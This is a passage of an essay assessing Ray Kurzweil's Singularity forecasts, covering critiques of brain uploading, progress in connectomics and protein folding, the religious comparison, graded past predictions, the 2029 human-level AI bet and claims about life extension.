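Marcus replied that how long something will take depends on the ratio of complexity to progress, not on complexity alone. He added that two hundred years ago nobody could have imagined reading a genome for a thousand dollars. He is correct, but he put no numbers on complexity or progress. His forecast of a century or two therefore has the same defect that Myers found in Kurzweil's, and so does Miller's, although Miller admitted to guessing.

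Myers thought Marcus had treated uploading as a matter of counting more parts. Two people's brains are equally complex, but someone who wants to survive in a machine needs a copy of his own brain. A perfect copy of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer's brain would not help him. Myers argued that the copy would have to be accurate down to individual molecules, and that physics limits how precisely anyone can manipulate them.

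The point about individuality is sound. The appeal to physics is weaker, because a simulation requires measuring molecules, not putting them in place. One reader suggested that the copy need only resemble the original as closely as a person waking up resembles the person who went to sleep. Myers allowed that a brain might tolerate some error, but he expected the result to resemble someone who had fallen off a building and been hit on the head with a hammer. Neither could say how much error a mind can survive. If it can survive a lot, the remaining problem is one of quantity after all, as Marcus said.

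### Proteins and connectomes since then

In 2010 Myers himself predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of the protein's functions. He was right, although requiring a complete description made the prediction unlikely to fail. In the same post he listed protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, as an unsolved first step. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. A protein's shape does not show when a cell makes it or how it affects the rest of the cell, so researchers would still need experiments to understand RHEB. But a problem that Myers had used to show how far off Kurzweil's goal was had been largely solved in about ten years.

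Connectomes have grown even faster. In *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), Myers quoted with delight the view of the study behind the 1,700 synapses that there was no reason to stop "until the results are boring". That study covered a piece of tissue about 12 microns on a side. Ten years later, Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025) announced a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Researchers had recorded the animal's brain activity while it watched film clips, then cut the tissue into about 28,000 slices and used AI to trace the neurons through them. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick had cited a wiring diagram of this size as an example of the impossible.

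Going from 1,700 synapses to 523 million is a 300,000-fold increase, or a doubling every six or seven months. Miller's figures imply that a human brain has about 300,000 times as many synapses as the 523 million. At the same pace, researchers would finish a human connectome in about 2035.

Extrapolating from costs gives a very different date. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. At $100 each, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. If the trend continued, the cost would not fall to $3 billion, about what the Human Genome Project cost, until the 2080s. Human neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva, although AI is now reducing the cost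 of checking the results.

The first extrapolation is the less trustworthy of the two, because it compares a tiny, exhaustively reconstructed sample with a map that has been only partly checked. In the largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, researchers have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. According to The New York Times (2025), mapping a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with current methods. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete map by number of neurons, which covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly and contains 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain call modelling the human brain "out of reach".

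Still, people can argue about these dates because for mapping there is now what Myers asked for in 2010: a count of what researchers have done, an estimate of the total and a measured rate. Nobody has these figures yet for understanding the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues would like brain emulation to succeed, but they write that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and that how to infer a brain's function from its structure is still an unsolved problem.

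The main obstacle to simulating a human brain is now a lack of data about neurons rather than a lack of computing power. In 2010 an IBM researcher estimated that such a simulation would take at least 36.8 petaflops, and supercomputers passed that speed in 2013. Programmers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and very little data on how real ones behave. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years, but software models still reproduce only some of its behaviour.

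## Whether the Singularity is a forecast or a faith

Myers attacked Kurzweil's standing as well as his claims about biology. In posts from August 2010, he compared Kurzweil to Criswell, the television psychic, and to Deepak Chopra, who uses the vocabulary of quantum physics to sell spiritual healing. With both comparisons, he accused Kurzweil of presenting prophecy in scientific language. Other critics called belief in the Singularity a religion outright, often using the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Myers does not use the phrase in those posts, though *Is the Singularity Near?* mentions a version of it just before discussing Myers' criticisms.

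### Where the phrase comes from

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, a moment when Christ will lift living believers into heaven together with the resurrected dead. People usually trace the joke that the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), whose heroine mocks a faction that has given up human bodies for machine minds. Shalizi quotes that wording in his review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. The faction does achieve transcendence, so the heroine's mockery is partly misplaced.

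Doctorow (2007), in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, credited MacLeod with the phrase that stuck, "the rapture of the nerds". MacLeod seems to have borrowed it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online conversation with readers, the novelist Charles Stross wrote that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where.

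Enthusiasts were making similar jokes about themselves. Red Herring (1999) reported "the technorapture" as a joke among the Extropians, a Californian movement that hoped to defeat ageing. The blogger lethargic_man quotes a passage from Stross's fiction in which a character dismisses the Singularity as "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". Yet Stross told his readers that he was a sceptic, not a hater, and that uploading to an AI heaven would be "kind of cool". The phrase became more hostile when journalists took it up. The science writer John Horgan used "rapture of the geeks" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* and called the movement a cult there.

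### What the two beliefs share

In *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (First Things, 2011), Wesley J. Smith argued that both beliefs name a specific moment, rest on faith and promise victory over death. The article appeared the day before a date on which the radio preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture.

The idea of a specific moment fits Kurzweil badly, because he told the novelist Cory Doctorow in the interview *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* that the Singularity "will be gradual, smooth", a great leap made up of many small steps. The victory over death does describe his views well. In his book, he promises that we will be able to live as long as we want, and he hopes to bring back the dead too. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers. He expects an AI to combine them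 with DNA from the grave and with memories that microscopic robots would collect from his own brain. The result might convince people who knew his father, but the AI would have to invent the father's private memories because none of these sources contain them.

In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, published by Religion Dispatches, the religion scholar Robert Geraci extends the comparison to behaviour. He describes a movement with sacred books, a promise of salvation and bodily practices, most of which aim to keep believers alive until uploading is possible. Kurzweil, for example, was taking 150 pills a day in 2011.

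In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2011) likens the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the medieval great chain of being, which ranked everything from minerals through plants, animals and humans up to angels and God. The chapter divides history into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to a final stage in which "the universe wakes up", and human-computer hybrids and the Singularity occupy the top places. Kurzweil also calls the spread of intelligence through the cosmos "the destiny of the universe", and Pigliucci asks who laid out that destiny.

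This objection is stronger than a list of parallels because it targets a claim that biology contradicts. Natural selection has no goal, and Myers makes the same point with his comparison to the ancestry of cows. However, Kurzweil's forecasts about computers don't need a cosmic goal.

Pigliucci made another argument, which he thought might be decisive. If technological civilisations naturally end in a Singularity that fills the universe with intelligence, some older civilisation should have done this already, but there is no sign of it. This counts against Kurzweil's sixth epoch but doesn't affect his 2029 forecast, since a civilisation could build machines as clever as itself and never leave its planet. Several of Pigliucci's readers complained that he had refuted only Kurzweil and had not addressed the separate idea that intelligent machines will design more intelligent ones. He answered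 that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the field.

### Faith and evidence

A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Restoring sight to the blind was a miracle in the Gospels, and cataract surgery now does it routinely. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick made a similar point in the comments under Doctorow's 2007 essay. He noted that Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, had in 1986 called its overlap with religious expectations of the millennium "an ironic accident of the calendar". Broderick insisted that the Singularity is a metaphor drawn from an exponential graph, but admitted that people mix it with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads". This mixing gives the comparison some value. People who badly want a conclusion tend to examine the evidence for it less carefully, so a forecast of eternal life needs more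 checking than one about disk drives.

In an email quoted in *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite* (2011), Kurzweil called the comparison to religion "incorrect" because religions rest on faith, while his thesis rests on "a detailed scientific analysis of the history of technology". But Kevin Kelly, who had discussed the subject with him at length, said that Kurzweil had an answer for every objection and no doubt at all, and agreed that this was faith in the traditional sense.

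The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors make the charge more precise by calling believers fideists, people who hold a belief on faith without rational support (Bringsjord, 2011). Whether that is fair depends on the evidence for each forecast and on how the believer responds to objections.

Kurzweil has sometimes conceded objections, which suggests that he has had doubts. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* suggested that programmers could let computer models of a scanned brain evolve until one of them worked as a mind. Doctorow objected that evolution needs a test for which candidates survive, and nobody knows how a machine could tell which of a trillion models was conscious. Kurzweil admitted, "It is a sleight of hand", and referred Doctorow to a fuller treatment in his next book.

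Kurzweil's followers vary too. A writer for Skepchick, a sceptics' blog, expected a cult at the Singularity Summit of August 2010, whose press coverage had provoked Myers. The writer had found religious language among enthusiasts online, but reported that all but a fervent few at the summit were sober and rational. One visitor's impression is weak evidence, though it carries a little more weight because the writer had expected the opposite.

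Critics also draw contradictory conclusions from the 2045 date. Pigliucci called it convenient because Kurzweil would probably be dead by then and could not be embarrassed. Kelly has said that people who predict utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, which the magazine profile *I, Robot* calls "doable". If critics find a date suspicious whether or not the forecaster lives to see it, their suspicion cannot depend on the date.

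### Predictions that have fallen due

Myers accused Kurzweil of choosing dates too distant for anyone to hold him to them, but this is untrue of many of his forecasts. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, only ten years ahead, in considerable detail. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, checked some of these predictions and a few others in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010).

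In February 2005 Kurzweil told an audience, "By 2010 computers will disappear." He said they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings, and images would go straight to the retina. This was wrong if he meant it literally. A looser reading is that people would do on phones and tablets what they had once done on desktop machines, but Rennie pointed out that such devices were already on sale in 2005, so on that reading the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it.

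Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 "people typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", joined in a network. Few people carried a dozen chips in 2009, even counting those in credit cards, and hardly any of those chips communicated with each other, apart from those in a phone and its earpiece. He also expected the American economy to grow without interruption through 2019, but the 2008 recession ended that growth.

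Kurzweil also had successes. In 1990 he predicted that portable computers would become gateways to "international networks of libraries, data bases, and information services" early in the next century. About 2 million people had Internet access then, and 124 million had it by 2000. The prediction was accurate, though less original in light of Rennie's reply that the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers.

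Kurzweil's own scores are much higher than Rennie's account would suggest. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book. He marked 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a few years. Together these gave him a score of 94.4 per cent. In his full report later that year, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book, and his score fell to 86 per cent. PJ Media's *The World's Top Futurist Predicts We're 10 Years From Immortality* (2024) cites the 86 per cent figure, with 17 predictions "partially correct" and three "wrong", as a reason to take his newer forecasts seriously.

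Both scores count predictions that came true late as correct, which is a serious flaw when the dispute is about dates. They also depend on generous interpretation. For example, Kurzweil maintained that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009, as he had predicted, but a 2008 market survey forecast that they would make up only a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and about 6 per cent of the market for other chips.

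Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to grade the same book. He extracted 172 predictions for 2009, and they judged roughly half true or mostly true. In a second exercise, volunteers judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 false. Armstrong recruited through LessWrong, an online community that takes the Singularity seriously, so the graders had no obvious reason to be harsh. Kurzweil's accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, and when he was wrong, he usually expected things too early. Several of the technologies he predicted too early, including driverless taxis and spoken translation by phone, are now in everyday use.

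One of Kurzweil's deadlines for understanding the brain has also passed. He told Doctorow in about 2005 that "realistic simulations and models of all the regions" of the brain were twenty years away. He also said that researchers had modelled a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred, and that knowledge of the brain's workings was doubling every year. If they had modelled 24 of 300 regions, fewer than four doublings would have covered the rest, and they should have finished in about 2009. They had not finished even by 2025, so either the early models covered much less than Kurzweil thought or knowledge was not doubling every year.

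### The 2029 date, seen from December 2026

Kurzweil has less room to interpret his 2029 forecast generously, because he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Under the rules, three judges hold two-hour typed conversations with a machine and with three people, and the machine must pass as human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a character. Those conversations lasted only five minutes, so the bet sets a much harder test.

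Passing as a person is also different from doing a person's work, and the evidence on work is mixed. The case for Kurzweil is strongest in mathematics. Scott Aaronson, a milder sceptic who allowed a century for such machines in *The Singularity Is Far*, described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

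Costs have also fallen faster than Kurzweil projected. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. Kurzweil's projection for computing needed a doubling every ten months. The measures are not quite the same, since better methods reduce the cost of a score even when the chips stay the same.

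However, Epoch AI also gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. The tasks came from a single organisation, but the results show why "human-level" is an awkward target. Systems of the same generation can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and still fall short of a competent analyst.

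In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By this he means roughly a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is therefore no longer early by the standards of the field's leaders. However, Legg's estimate does not independently support Kurzweil's, because Legg has credited Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with shaping his expectations. A 2029 forecast is now reasonable on a definition like Legg's, but three years may well be too few if the machine must match specialists at everything they do.

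Engineers built today's models without reverse-engineering the brain. They trained artificial neural networks on enormous quantities of text and other data, with ever more computation. The networks are loosely inspired by neurons, but their abilities didn't come from studying the human cortex. If Kurzweil is right about 2029, he will have been right about the growth of computing but wrong about where the software would come from. Washington Monthly's summary of his thesis, which left out the software, turned out to be closer to events than his own account.

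Myers can accept all of this, since he had expected great advances in AI and his criticism was about brains. But the progress weakens an inference many readers drew from his posts, that human-level AI must be far off because understanding the brain is far off.

### Living long enough

Kurzweil's forecasts about the body need to be treated separately from his forecasts about machine intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his 2024 claim that after 2029 people will reach longevity escape velocity, gaining more than a year of life per year. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was impressed by Kurzweil's prediction about machine intelligence but much less taken with the idea that Kurzweil would live forever, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *An appalling place* (2024).

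Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that life expectancy in the world's leading country had risen by about three months a year since 1840. Kurzweil's forecast requires at least four times that rate among people who are already old. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose from 78.7 years in 2010 to 79.0 in 2024, or about eight days a year. The acceleration has not begun in the population as a whole, though averages would not immediately show a breakthrough that reached only a few patients.

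Earlier predictions of this kind have failed. Red Herring described a couple who, in the late 1990s, saw no need for exercise or cryonics because they expected science to make ageing irrelevant within 25 years, a period that ended in about 2024. Kurzweil was more careful in print. In his 1999 book, an imaginary woman from the future tells him that new drugs have eliminated most cancers as a major killer, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict this. Rennie said this exchange let Kurzweil have it both ways.

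Horgan objected in 2010 that a decade of genome data had produced little medicine. He would have to qualify that now, since regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023, but the approval came twenty years after scientists finished sequencing the genome. Part of the delay comes from how long medical evidence takes to gather. An AI can propose a drug in an afternoon, but doctors can learn whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives only by following patients for years. Kurzweil complained to Doctorow that regulators ignore the deaths their delays cause. Faster approval would bring treatments to patients sooner, but it would not shorten the time it takes to learn how long those patients live.
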